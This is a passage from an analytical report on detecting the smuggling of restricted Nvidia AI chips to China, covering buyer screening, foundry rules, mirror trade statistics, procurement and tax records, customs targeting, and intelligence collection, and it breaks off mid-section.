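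| Server and price | Number for $2.5 billion | Power for the servers | Power for the whole site |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 at $281,000 | 8,900 | 91 MW | 118 MW |
| H100 at $227,000 | 11,000 | 112 MW | 146 MW |
| B200 at $450,000 | 5,600 | 79 MW | 103 MW |

The estimate stays above 100 megawatts in each case, partly because newer servers draw more power as well as costing more. Officials use a similar figure. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, they think Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the 100 megawatts of data-centre space its purchases required, when all the AI data centres running in Thailand totalled a few hundred megawatts.

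How large OBON's servers look against Thailand's total data-centre capacity depends on what that total includes. Kok and Latiff, in *Nvidia fallout throws spotlight on Southeast Asia's AI boom*, give a figure of 3,400 megawatts for 42 Thai data centres as of February 2026. The figure appears alongside investment totals, so it probably includes unbuilt sites, and it isn't limited to AI. OBON's servers would have taken up about 3% of that capacity, which sounds unremarkable, but they would have needed a third of the total if Thailand had, say, 300 megawatts of running AI capacity.

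A better comparison is with the sites OBON could use. The Japanese company DataSection publicly announced a plan for an AI data centre near Bangkok with 587 B200 servers (Telecompaper, *DataSection to deploy 4,696 Nvidia B200 GPUs at Thailand AI data centre*). On the same assumptions as the table, that site would need roughly 11 megawatts. OBON would have needed about ten such sites, or leases for the equivalent space.

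Nvidia rejects the reasoning. A spokesperson told Bloomberg, in remarks quoted by Engadget, that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country was "an opportunity for America, not a 'red flag' to be feared", and said a young company can borrow against its servers to secure data-centre space. Cloud companies do order chips before their buildings are ready, and a seller who insisted on finished data centres would lose honest customers. But a company with a growth plan can also produce a lease, a building contract or a letter from an electricity supplier. BIS's red flag concerns a data centre that can't confirm it has the infrastructure, so Nvidia's reply is adequate only if OBON had such documents. Servers also lose value quickly, which gives an honest buyer a strong reason not to leave thousands of them in boxes.

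A better defence is that BIS published its red flag on power in May 2025, after OBON had been buying for at least a year. The early orders were also small enough to be believable. Sales to Company-1 came to nearly $100 million in the quarter ending June 2024, enough at Earthmade's price for about 355 servers, which would need less than 5 megawatts. The discrepancy becomes obvious only when someone adds up the orders over several quarters.

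Super Micro's compliance staff noticed the growth. They audited Company-1 and paused shipments in October 2024, paused them again briefly in April 2025, and ordered another review that August. Prosecutors say members of the scheme prepared for the review by setting out dummy servers. Several days after the visit, BIS asked for a hold on all shipments to the company. Screening had flagged the customer more than once, but the follow-up failed because reviewers relied on what the customer showed them.

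### Why most flagged buyers are honest

Sellers have a reason to hesitate over a red flag. Even a good screen produces mostly false alarms if diversion is rare.

Take a hypothetical group of 10,000 buyers, of whom 1%, or 100, divert chips. The screen flags 90% of the diverters and 5% of the honest buyers. That gives 90 diverters and 495 honest firms, 585 flagged buyers in all. The share of them who are diverting is

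(0.01 × 0.90) ÷ (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15.

About 15% of the flagged buyers are diverting, and the rest are innocent. The screen also misses ten diverters, who are among the more than 9,400 buyers it clears.

The real rates are unknown, but the example shows why it makes sense that a red flag obliges the seller to ask questions rather than refuse the sale. Refusing everyone on the list would turn away more than five honest customers for each diverter. The example also shows that staff are needed to follow up the flags. If an analyst needs two days for each flagged buyer, 585 buyers take 1,170 working days, more than five people's work for a year. An organisation that buys the screening software without hiring those people will build up a queue, and staff under pressure to clear it will start accepting weak answers.

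A second check greatly increases the share of suspects who are diverting, provided its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose investigators put the 585 buyers through such a check, with the same accuracy as the first. It flags 81 of the 90 diverters and about 25 of the 495 honest firms, so 77% of the remaining suspects are diverting, though nine more diverters escape. A forged end-user certificate that fooled the first analyst will probably fool the second too, so the second check needs evidence that the buyer doesn't control, such as confirmation from a landlord or power company, or bank records showing who paid.

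Screening is also more accurate when it concentrates on riskier buyers. If 10% of a group are diverting chips, about two-thirds of the buyers flagged by a single pass of the same screen are diverters. This supports closer scrutiny of resellers and new cloud firms along known smuggling routes. But a flag that covers too many buyers wastes the effort. BIS's first red flag is that the customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, and its second is that the customer's purchases rose significantly after that date. Together they must describe much of the AI industry, which has grown enormously since 2022. If such a flag catches half of all honest buyers, fewer than 2% of flagged buyers in the earlier hypothetical group are diverting. It is useful only in combination with other flags.

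Sellers can avoid screening individual buyers by refusing to ship to a whole region, but this blocks legitimate data centres as well as smugglers. In late November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had blocked AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang*.

### Chip factories and the Huawei case

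A contract chip factory makes chips that other companies design, so unlike a seller of finished servers, it may not know what it is selling. The customer can lie about the chip's performance as well as about who will receive it.

In October 2024 TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, found a chip made by TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of American restrictions. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, came under suspicion because TSMC had made a matching chip for it. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. In January 2025 BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List and issued new due-diligence rules for chip factories.

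BIS (2025) explained why factories could not rely on their customers' word. Under the earlier guidance, a factory had to be suspicious of a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. But a chip with fewer transistors could still exceed the performance limit. A customer could also order a chip just under the threshold and have another company package it into a more powerful product. The factory might not be able to check by inspecting the design, because performance is hard to judge from a design file and the contract may forbid the factory to analyse it.

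BIS therefore turned to things that manufacturers can verify. A factory always knows which generation of manufacturing process it is using, and it can establish the transistor count together with the company that packages the chip. Since 31 January 2025, factories and packagers have had to presume that a chip made with an advanced process is a restricted AI chip, and that it needs a licence for any destination in the world. They can overcome the presumption in three ways:

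- The US government has approved the chip's designer.
- The designer counts as "authorised". It must have its headquarters in Taiwan or certain other countries, have no parent in China or another embargoed country, and agree to supply information that the factory passes to BIS.
- The factory or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished chip's transistor count is low enough.

Authorised status was meant to be temporary. Since 13 April 2026, designers have also had to apply for full approval, and their authorised status expires 180 days after they apply.

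The November 2026 rule tightened the last of these options. According to Morrison Foerster, it narrowed the ways factories and packagers can overcome the presumption when a designer is neither approved nor authorised. The remaining ways depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, so for some designers, measuring the chip is no longer always enough. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to repeat the alleged Sophgo route under its own name. A designer that is based in an acceptable country but secretly works for Huawei could still pass, unless the government's review of applicants exposes the connection.

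### Auditing the sellers

All of these checks rely on companies to turn down sales. A seller can screen carelessly for years because nobody routinely reads its files. Avellar and Grunewald propose that accredited outside auditors check whether exporters have screened their customers as BIS recommends. They judge that such audits would be moderately effective and would intrude little on the companies. The audits could start within about a year, although BIS does not yet have a system for accrediting auditors.

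An audit would mainly provide evidence about the seller. An auditor could establish whether staff asked for ownership papers and whether a sales manager overruled their doubts, which would help BIS show what the company knew. An audit would do less to catch a buyer with convincing documents, because a careful seller would have accepted them too. Auditors also need protection from the people they deal with. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that Company-1 paid for off-site entertainment for one of the company's auditors during the August 2025 visit.

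Resale limits what any audit of Nvidia could find. Nvidia sells some chips directly, but many go through server makers such as Super Micro or Dell, or through distributors who supply smaller resellers. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller plans to divert the chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that smugglers had taken Nvidia chips into China, but said the diversion happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He denied that the company had knowingly broken the rules.

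Representative Brian Mast was unimpressed after hearing from Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, in private. He said the company's controls had probably been suited to a maker of video-game chips, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls, consisting of the directors Suzanne Nora Johnson (chair), Stephen Neal and John Dabiri. The committee is to meet at least quarterly and hire outside experts. The company's trade-compliance and national-security teams were to report to the committee and to Colette Kress, who was interim chief executive during Huang's brief absence that month.

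Huang returned within days, while an independent panel was still investigating reports that foreign intelligence had targeted him. On 30 November Nvidia announced three senior posts. A chief compliance officer will oversee export controls and other rules, and a chief security officer will report to Huang. A vice-president for global intelligence and national security will lead a team that includes people with government experience and assesses the risks of products and customers, according to Business Today's *Nvidia creates new security and compliance roles*. The team could do some of the work of BIS's intelligence unit, but without access to classified files.

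The compliance chief's reporting line drew the most criticism. Nvidia first said the chief would report to the board's governance committee, then changed this to Huang and the full board. Adrian Balfour, who runs an advisory firm, said that reporting to both was normal and that what mattered was who could "hire, fire and determine compensation". John Busenbark, a management professor at Notre Dame, called the post "almost certainly more ceremonial than substantive" in The Straits Times' *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Jensen Huang, raising governance concerns*. Balfour's test is more useful, and Nvidia has not explained how the two reporting lines will work.

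Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after shipment and to require cloud firms outside the United States to run its chip-tracking software. It has not disclosed how it will enforce these requirements or what penalties will apply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Huang told the Senate that Teter had already put the Singapore firm Megaspeed on a no-sale list after Nvidia was obstructed when it tried to inspect some shipments.

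## Finding diversion in trade, company and procurement records

A seller's checks mostly end when the goods leave its warehouse, but later shipments and sales also create records. A server sent from Taiwan through Malaysia and Hong Kong to a laboratory in Xi'an passes through several customs services, and companies with registered owners buy it or sign for it along the way. Many of these records are public or for sale, so journalists and non-profit researchers can look for diverted chips without a search warrant.

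### Joining one record to another

| Record | Who creates it | What an analyst can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade statistics | Customs services and statistics offices | Sudden growth on a route; gaps between two countries' figures | No company names; broad product categories |
| Shipment records | Traders and carriers; data firms resell them | Buyer, seller, date, value, description | The shipper writes the description; many countries release nothing |
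| Company registers | The companies | Owners, directors, age, address | Nominee owners; foreign parents |
| Tenders and contract awards | Public buyers, including Chinese universities and military units | The chip wanted, the price, the winning bidder | No proof of delivery |
| Loan filings and tax invoices | Lenders, leasing firms, sellers | Equipment model, quantity, owner | Little on how the equipment entered the country |
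| Resale listings | Dealers | Stock, price, sometimes a photographed serial number | Dealers exaggerate, and several may advertise the same goods |

Shipment records include customs declarations and bills of lading, the receipts on which a carrier lists the cargo, its sender and its recipient.

An analyst starts from something odd in one record, such as a jump in trade, an unknown company or a contract for a banned chip, and looks for the same party, goods or dates in a record from another source. C4ADS, an American non-profit that traces illicit trade, did this with the New York Times in 2024. Its researchers searched more than 100,000 Chinese procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted Nvidia chips. They then searched trade records and found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers containing such chips from Taiwan. The company had also sent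 similar hardware to a recipient in Beijing, so it was a likely middleman, although the hardware sent to Beijing may not have been the servers from Taiwan.

Sometimes a company's name is enough to start an inquiry. Bloomberg used data from two trade-tracking firms, ImportGenius and NBD, to follow servers with Nvidia chips from Malaysia through India to Russia. The shipper was Shreya Life Sciences, a little-known pharmaceutical company in Mumbai, according to Law (2024), in *Indian Company Allegedly Found Shipping NVIDIA AI Chips From Malaysia To Russia*.

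Many investigations cannot identify everyone involved in a sale. In All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), open-source investigators followed chips to a buyer called Chengdu Huo Feng Technology. They found an address for the company in Chengdu's high-tech zone but could not find the company itself. They also could not identify the supplier, because a freight forwarder was between it and the buyer. A serial number would help because it identifies a particular machine, but usually only the manufacturer can match it to the first buyer, so an outsider has to ask the manufacturer or pass the number to BIS.

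Before calling a shipment smuggled, analysts have to test the innocent explanations. The buyer may have owned the chips before the controls began, a licence may cover them, or they may have stopped in a third country for testing. Analysts should also grade each claim separately. A university's tender can make it nearly certain that the university wanted H100s, while the claim that anyone smuggled them remains a guess. As a rough rule, a single record supports low confidence in diversion, and two independent records that agree support moderate confidence. High confidence also requires evidence against the innocent explanations.

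### Mirror statistics

Mirror analysis compares one country's recorded exports with its partner's recorded imports of the same goods over the same period. The economist Jagdish Bhagwati used it in 1964 to estimate customs fraud in Turkey. *The Use of Mirror Data by Customs Administrations* (Geourjon, Laporte and Montagnat-Rentier, 2023), an International Monetary Fund manual, explains how customs services can use the method to find suspicious trade.

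Suppose country A makes servers, country B is a trading hub and country C is subject to A's export controls. All the figures are invented.

| Servers, one year | $ million |
|---|---|
| A's recorded exports to B | 400 |
| B's recorded imports from A | 309 |
| B's imports without freight and insurance, which A doesn't count | 300 |
| Gap | 100 |
| Left A in December and reached B in January | −40 |
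| Billed to firms in B but delivered to country D | −40 |
| Unexplained | 20 |

The analyst then finds that C recorded $20.6 million of servers from A, although A recorded no exports to C. Taking off the same 3% for freight and insurance leaves $20 million. Geourjon and colleagues call such an entry an "orphan import", and they call an export that the destination never records a "lost export". Because the two amounts match, it is reasonable to suspect that servers declared for B went to C. The amounts could still match by chance, for example if C's buyers had bought second-hand servers in D.

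If the smugglers had declared the servers on arrival in B and then sent them on, A's and B's figures would agree, as is likely in many false-destination schemes. The analyst would have to compare B's exports with C's imports. If the smugglers described the servers as power adapters when they left B, B's records would understate server exports and overstate adapter exports. An analyst who looked only at the total for electronics could miss both errors.

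Geourjon and colleagues, writing for customs services trying to collect import taxes, assume that the importer is usually the one who lies, because the exporter has little reason to. Under export controls, the exporter has the stronger reason to lie. Buying restricted Nvidia chips is legal in China, as Reuters noted in The Straits Times' *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro and Dell servers*, so a Chinese importer may describe them accurately after a dealer in Malaysia has disguised them. Customs services also tend to check imports more carefully than exports. The import record is therefore usually more reliable, though pressure from Beijing to buy domestic chips gives some importers a motive to be vague.

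Most gaps between two countries' trade records have innocent causes, even when the gaps are very large. In 2024, US and Mexican figures for American semiconductor exports to Mexico differed by about $10.2 billion, according to the OECD's *The re-export puzzle* (2026). Under international guidelines, an exporting country records the last known destination, while an importing country records where the goods were made. When a chip made in Asia passes through the United States to Mexico, the United States counts an export to Mexico and Mexico counts an import from Asia.

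Transit trade has a similar effect. Goods that change planes in Singapore without entering its customs territory do not appear in Singapore's statistics, though the country that sent them may have recorded Singapore as the destination. Re-exports, which do enter the statistics, make up roughly 90% of Hong Kong's exports. The OECD found that only about 30% of countries report the value and destination of their re-exports.

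Billing addresses can mislead too. All Eyes on Wagner found Indian companies importing A100 chips from Nvidia's Singapore branch by way of Taiwan. Anyone who assumed that the chips shipped from the seller's address would have traced them to Singapore, though they may never have been there.

Tariff codes are also too broad to isolate AI chips. International trade databases share codes only to six digits. Nvidia classifies its servers under 8471.50 and its accelerator cards under 8473.30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. The first code also covers processing units for ordinary computers, and the second covers computer parts in general. When the US government imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips in January 2026, it had to add performance thresholds to the three codes it named, as EY (2026) describes. Importers using those codes must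 declare whether each product is covered, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*.

Taiwan's export figures for April 2025 show how little trade data can prove. Taiwanese exports of graphics processors to Malaysia reached $2.74 billion that month, 3,400% above the 2023 level, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025*. Smugglers may have bought some of the processors, but Malaysia was also building data centres, and buyers had reason to hurry before the Diffusion Rule's deadline of 15 May. The surge gave investigators a good reason to examine the importers, but they could not tell from it where any particular server went.

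Mirror data also arrives late. The United Nations' Comtrade database takes at least a year to assemble reasonably complete figures, and by then the chips have long been in use.

### The C4ADS study

*Covert Compute* (C4ADS, 2026) uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records to describe three pathways by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China.

The first is purchasing by Chinese universities and research institutes. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, a fact sheet from the same investigation, covers contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. In that period the institutions obtained at least 56 restricted chips worth 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million). The chips were often part of large orders covering many products, and regional resellers with no established right to sell Nvidia goods handled many of the deals.

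The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, awarded a contract for four A100s to a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. This is not strong evidence of smuggling, because Chinese firms could buy A100s legally until 2022 and the supplier may have had old stock. The fact sheet also lists a request from Shanghai Maritime University for two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards, but the university had not yet awarded the contract.

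The second pathway runs through trading companies. C4ADS found 50 shipments, together worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They included A100 and H100 chips. Two Hong Kong companies, Profit New Limited and ELB International Limited, were the dominant importers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

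Profit New traded $8.7 million of chips on one day in March 2025. If the $13.4 million includes that day's trade, it accounts for about two-thirds of the total, so the "consistent pattern" that C4ADS describes depends heavily on one company's unusual day. It is more suspicious that some valuable shipments had no entries for weight, freight or insurance, and that some had import values ending in several zeros. Vietnam has chip-testing plants, which are a legitimate reason to send chips there from Taiwan, but testing alone does not explain why some then went to Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware calls this route technically legal, but American re-export rules apply to such shipments wherever they start.

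The third pathway is opaque ownership, which C4ADS illustrates with Megaspeed, the Singapore firm already under American investigation. Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, and C4ADS says the firm's ultimate owners may have ties to China. Tom's Hardware treats all of that hardware as having gone to China, but the study claims far less. The contracts and shipments C4ADS counted total about $15 million, enough for roughly 54 servers at the price in the Earthmade order.

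C4ADS reasonably says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume, because it examined about six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents named. The study cannot show that every contract ended in delivery, or that anyone in the supply chain knew where the chips were going. It also cannot be used to estimate a national total, because nobody knows what share of smuggled chips leaves a record. According to Tom's Hardware, C4ADS gets most of its funding from the US government, but readers can judge its findings by the records it cites.

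### Tenders, invoices and loan filings in China

Researchers have searched Chinese military purchasing records since before the chip controls existed, and most of the records are irrelevant. For its report *Silicon Twist*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) analysed 66,000 purchase records from 2020 and found 24 contracts for 97 AI chips.

The business-intelligence firm WireScreen later examined more than 3,800 procurement records from military and government bodies. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, describes a network of 374 companies and says that suppliers often hid American chips inside servers sold as "domestic". According to Thubron, in *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims*, the records include about 500 instances of military units seeking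 Nvidia products between 2019 and 2025. That period begins well before the controls, and a request shows only what a unit wanted. Costello said the data proved "directly and irrefutably" that US technology was equipping China's military. That claim is reasonable for completed purchases, but the 500 requests can't all be counted as purchases.

McFaul and Bresnick are more cautious in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. They found documents in which a military laboratory asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025 and a unit sought rented supercomputer time with older Nvidia chips in July 2024. They say they can't assess from such documents how much American hardware the military uses.

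A contract award is stronger evidence than a tender because it shows that the buyer has chosen a supplier. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) compared Nvidia's public list of partners with award records and found that at least 23 of the more than 120 Chinese partners had won bids since 2022 to supply institutions on the Entity List for their military ties. The awards do not prove delivery, and not every deal involved Nvidia products. Nvidia replied that any company can join its partner network and that joining doesn't mean the company receives products.

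Proof of delivery may not show when the chips were exported. In 2024 Reuters found ten Chinese institutions that had acquired banned Nvidia chips through resellers, but it could not determine whether the resellers had stocked up before the rules tightened. Nvidia said the tenders specified products that had been widely available before then.

That explanation is less plausible for newer chips. In November 2026 Reuters reported that Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which conducts research on military aircraft and missiles, had bought two H200s for 874,700 yuan, about $123,000. Outlook India's *Nvidia H200 Chips in China* reports that the procurement record on the university's website was dated 21 October. Nvidia began shipping the H200 in 2024, when sales to China already required a licence, so there could be no legal stock from before the controls. BIS has licensed some H200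 sales to China since January 2026, but NDTV Profit's *Chinese Military University Is On US Blacklist Since 2001* explains that this change did not lift the restrictions on blacklisted bodies like this university. A licensed Chinese buyer could have resold the two chips, or a smuggler could have supplied them. Reuters could not find contact details for the supplier, Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia H200 chips reach Chinese universities through local suppliers and rented servers*.

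The university also rented computing power under five contracts with Chinese companies. Its cybersecurity school awarded two of them in January for servers with eight H200s each. BIS relaxed its H200 policy only in the middle of that month, so licensed chips had probably not reached those companies yet, and the servers had probably either entered China without a licence or were in another country. In all, Reuters reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026 and found other universities and institutes buying or renting restricted chips. The records are good evidence of what the institutions ordered but contain little about where the chips came from.

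Chinese tax invoices can show that a sale took place. Invoices from the State Taxation Administration recorded about 300 Super Micro and Dell servers that the Chinese firm Sharetronic sold to a Shenzhen subsidiary for $92 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*. The invoices list the server models but not the chips, though every chip those models could hold was subject to US export controls on China at the time. The price, around $300,000 a server, is close to what Earthmade allegedly paid for H100 servers. Bloomberg, which found the invoices, could not determine where Sharetronic got the machines.

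One case came from financing filings. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, had signed contracts in August worth 432 million yuan to rent 32 Super Micro servers with Nvidia's B300 chips (The Standard, *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts*). *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that the servers were in China and belonged to a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

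If the filings are accurate, the usual innocent explanations fail, because the B300 came out long after the controls began and is far too powerful to qualify for the relaxed licensing policy of January 2026. But it is still unclear whether the servers exist as described. Each was valued at 13.5 million yuan, or about $2 million, roughly 350% above the American price. A buyer might well pay that much for smuggled hardware, but a borrower could also inflate the value of equipment to raise a larger loan. A visit to the data centre or a list of serial numbers would settle this. Until then, the filings support moderate confidence that Moonshot rented restricted servers in China.

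### What open records miss

A small team can search thousands of transactions in open records and publish the documents, so others can check the work. A seller can then refuse a named buyer without waiting for BIS to act. Agencies can rarely publish secret intelligence, because doing so may expose the source.

But smugglers can avoid leaving public records. In October 2024 Alan Hsu's company bought 60 H100 baseboards, circuit boards that each connect up to eight chips, from Lenovo for $10.8 million, according to The Wire China. Hsu told Lenovo that the end user was American. A logistics company collected the boards in North Carolina and took them to New York, and they were then flown to Singapore and on to Hong Kong. Because the sale was domestic, it produced no export declaration. The US government keeps such declarations confidential anyway, and its public manifest data covers ships, not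 aircraft, so an outsider could not have found the boards in public American records.

A keyword search for "H200" would not find chips falsely described as "adapters", so a published count tends to miss careful smugglers. Resale evidence can instead inflate a count. In *Chip smuggling*, Epoch AI uses interviews, sale contracts and photographs of chips in China, and warns that some of the same chips probably appear in both its diversion and resale data. Adding the two would count those chips twice.

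Records can also omit key details or disappear. The Wire China found that some Chinese procurement notices already conceal the buyer's name, which generally indicates a sensitive state body. In 2023, Chinese data companies restricted foreign access to some corporate and procurement databases. Researchers keep their own copies, and C4ADS offers its holdings on request, but readers can no longer always compare a copy with the original. Buyers also learn from each published investigation which details to leave out in future.

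### How customs agencies choose what to inspect

Customs officers can read the declarations behind the public trade statistics. Each declaration gives the importer or exporter, invoice value, weight, quantity and often a more detailed product code than the six-digit one used in international data. Officers can also demand documents from traders and third parties, and ask a foreign customs service for its records.

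The World Customs Organization advises customs agencies to find a gap, propose a fraud that could explain it, test the idea with physical checks and use the results to improve the rules for selecting cargo (WCO). Geourjon and colleagues recommend sorting the gaps first, because most have harmless causes and a statistical result alone is not legal proof of an offence. Once officers strongly suspect fraud, they can add an alert to the customs computer system to flag similar declarations. The system should also select new types of transaction, declarations that its own analysis rates as risky, and a random sample. The random sample matters because smugglers can learn the other criteria, and because officers can use it to estimate how much those criteria miss.

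For chips, a useful alert might combine a recently founded exporter, air freight to Hong Kong, a vague description and a blank freight field, since any one of these alone would flag too many legitimate shipments. An officer could then weigh the shipment, compare the result with the declared weight, and open a box. The Gatekeeper declarations had several such signs.

Geourjon and colleagues give some evidence that targeting works. One customs service told them that 15% of the unpaid duties it recovered after clearance came from audits prompted by mirror gaps. In Gabon between 2013 and 2015, by contrast, officers checked 90% of declarations and judged only 1.13% of those incorrect. Geourjon and colleagues suspect that widespread fraud there went undetected or unreported, which would mean that checking most declarations did not make up for poor targeting. These results concern import taxes,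 where the money recovered helps pay for finding fraud. A transit country usually collects nothing by stopping an illegal re-export, so its customs service has less reason to inspect one.

Customs services could find many diversions faster by exchanging declarations directly. American officers could check whether 27 servers declared for Kuala Lumpur had arrived there, and Malaysian officers could alert the Americans if the servers left again. Geourjon and colleagues found that existing arrangements between customs services could not yet supply such data routinely, so officers generally have to ask about one suspicious shipment at a time.

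## What intelligence agencies collect and how it reaches enforcers

A customs officer who has to ask a foreign agency about one shipment at a time needs a good reason to pick each shipment, and secret intelligence can provide it. Trade records contain what someone chose to declare, but an intercepted call between a broker and a buyer may reveal where the broker intends to send the servers. Agents and intercepts can also expose a hidden owner, a planned order, or a government's role in a purchase.

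Outsiders rarely see such material, and officials who discuss it usually give their conclusions without the evidence. At a congressional hearing in February 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga quoted Joshua Rudd, the general nominated to lead the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Rudd had said that China was "aggressively seeking to acquire advanced AI chips" to speed up its work on AI-enhanced weapons, according to New Kerala (2026). University tenders and tax invoices can't establish such a motive. The public has only Rudd's statement, though he may have seen intelligence that supports it.

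### What each source can answer

Suppose a company in Malaysia orders 200 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, and American analysts want to know whether the servers will stay there.

A human agent could tell an intelligence agency who asked for the servers and why, which is the hardest thing to learn from documents. But agents usually know only part of a business. A clerk in a Malaysian office may know that the servers are going on to Shenzhen but not that the firm there is buying for a military institute. Agents also exaggerate, especially if they are paid by the report, and recruiting one can take years, while servers cross a border in days.

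BIS got its leads in the Gatekeeper case from someone who worked for the accused man's company and a representative of a warehouse operator, not from spies. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends paying such informants. It suggests copying the US securities regulator's scheme, under which whistleblowers receive 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty and have collected over $2.2 billion since 2011. For chips already in an American warehouse, paying informants is probably a better investment than secret agents, who are more useful for learning what officials and buyers inside China intend.

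Intercepted communications could reveal the servers' real destination before they leave. Smugglers have to coordinate, and the notes and emails that investigators cite in the Gatekeeper and Earthmade cases suggest that they do much of it in writing. An agency that read such a message in time could have warned customs. But an intercept only contains what people told each other. A broker may promise servers that he doesn't have, and investigators may need months to identify the person behind a nickname in a chat group.

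American law also limits whom the agencies can monitor. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets them target foreigners abroad without a court order for each person. The number of people targeted under it more than tripled between 2014 and 2024, according to the Department of Justice's *FY 2027 Performance Budget Congressional Submission*. The agencies can't use it to target a Florida property company that buys chips. To monitor that company, investigators need a warrant or an order from the surveillance court, and in January 2026 the Justice Department office that applies for those orders was 27 posts short of its authorised staffing.

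Satellite images would show whether the Malaysian buyer has a data centre, how big it is, and whether it has the power lines and cooling equipment it would need. They are better at disproving a claim than confirming one, because an empty field at the stated address is strong evidence against the buyer's claim, while a finished building may contain anyone's servers or none. Images are most useful for very large orders. At about 14 kilowatts each, 200 servers need roughly 3 megawatts before cooling, which an existing building could supply without any visible change. A data centre for an order like OBON's, which would need over 100 megawatts, would be far harder to hide.

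Financial intelligence can identify who is paying. Banks in the Janford, Hao Global and Earthmade cases handled millions of dollars from abroad that made little sense for the businesses receiving them. But a bank sees the amount and the names of the payer and recipient, and often doesn't know what the money bought. American banks generally have 30 days to report a suspicious transaction after they notice it, and by then the servers could be running in Shenzhen. A payment in yuan between a Chinese broker and a Chinese laboratory may not pass through any bank that reports to the US Treasury.

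The quickest way to find out about the 200 servers may be to ask Malaysia, whose officers can enter the building. Kurland (2024), then the senior career official in BIS's enforcement arm, described several arrangements for sharing information with other governments. BIS had placed an analyst with Canada's border agency and agreed to exchange data with the European Union's anti-fraud office, which can see customs records from all 27 member countries. It had also set up three enforcement groups, one with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, one with the G7, and one with Japan and South Korea. Malaysia and Thailand belong to none of these groups.

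A foreign intelligence service normally decides how the recipient may use its information, so BIS might learn where smuggled servers went but be unable to cite this in a case. Two services may also be relying on the same informant, so their agreement would add nothing. But some governments will say privately what they would not say in public. Chung (2025), a former US intelligence officer, argues in *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence* that states worried about a political or economic backlash have been more willing to share information on smuggling through intelligence channels. Chung says those channels are narrow and ad hoc on AI, even among the closest allies.

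All five sources are weakest on end use inside China. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology explain that chips can move to another user after import, that shell companies can hide who benefits, and that China deliberately mixes civilian and military research. The relaxed H200 policy of January 2026 depends on knowing who uses the chips, who benefits and for what purpose. Tang and Tran ask, but do not answer, whether intelligence agencies are now best placed to make such rules enforceable. The agencies could plausibly catch a large transfer to a known military laboratory, but a licensed cloud company renting a few hundred chips to an army contractor would be much harder to detect.

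### From an intercept to a held shipment

Intelligence about the 200 servers would depend on priorities set long before the order. The director of national intelligence and the White House keep a classified list of subjects, the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, which guides what the agencies collect and how they spend their money. If export enforcement ranks low on it, the agencies probably won't be monitoring the broker's communications. In June 2025, CNAS urged the director to make collection on export enforcement a top priority. Chung made a similar case that September, arguing that the agencies would otherwise keep treating enforcement as a secondary task. Because the list is classified, the public can't check whether enforcement's ranking has changed.

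Suppose it has, and the NSA intercepts a message in which a broker tells a Shenzhen company that "the KL machines" will be in Hong Kong by the 20th. Analysts first have to work out which machines the broker means. They might match the date to the Malaysian order, find that the broker's cousin is a director of the buyer, and conclude with moderate confidence that some of the 200 servers will go to China. They should also record what would change their minds, such as evidence that the broker sells second-hand servers of his own.

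The original message can't go to most of the people who need it, because if it leaked, the broker would change phones and the NSA would lose his other conversations too. The agency therefore writes a version at a lower classification that omits how it learned the facts. It might read, "A Malaysian company that ordered 200 servers this month may intend to re-export them to China." But readers who can't see the source can't judge how reliable it is, and wording vague enough to protect the source may leave them too little to act on.

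Three kinds of official could use this version, and each needs something slightly different from it.

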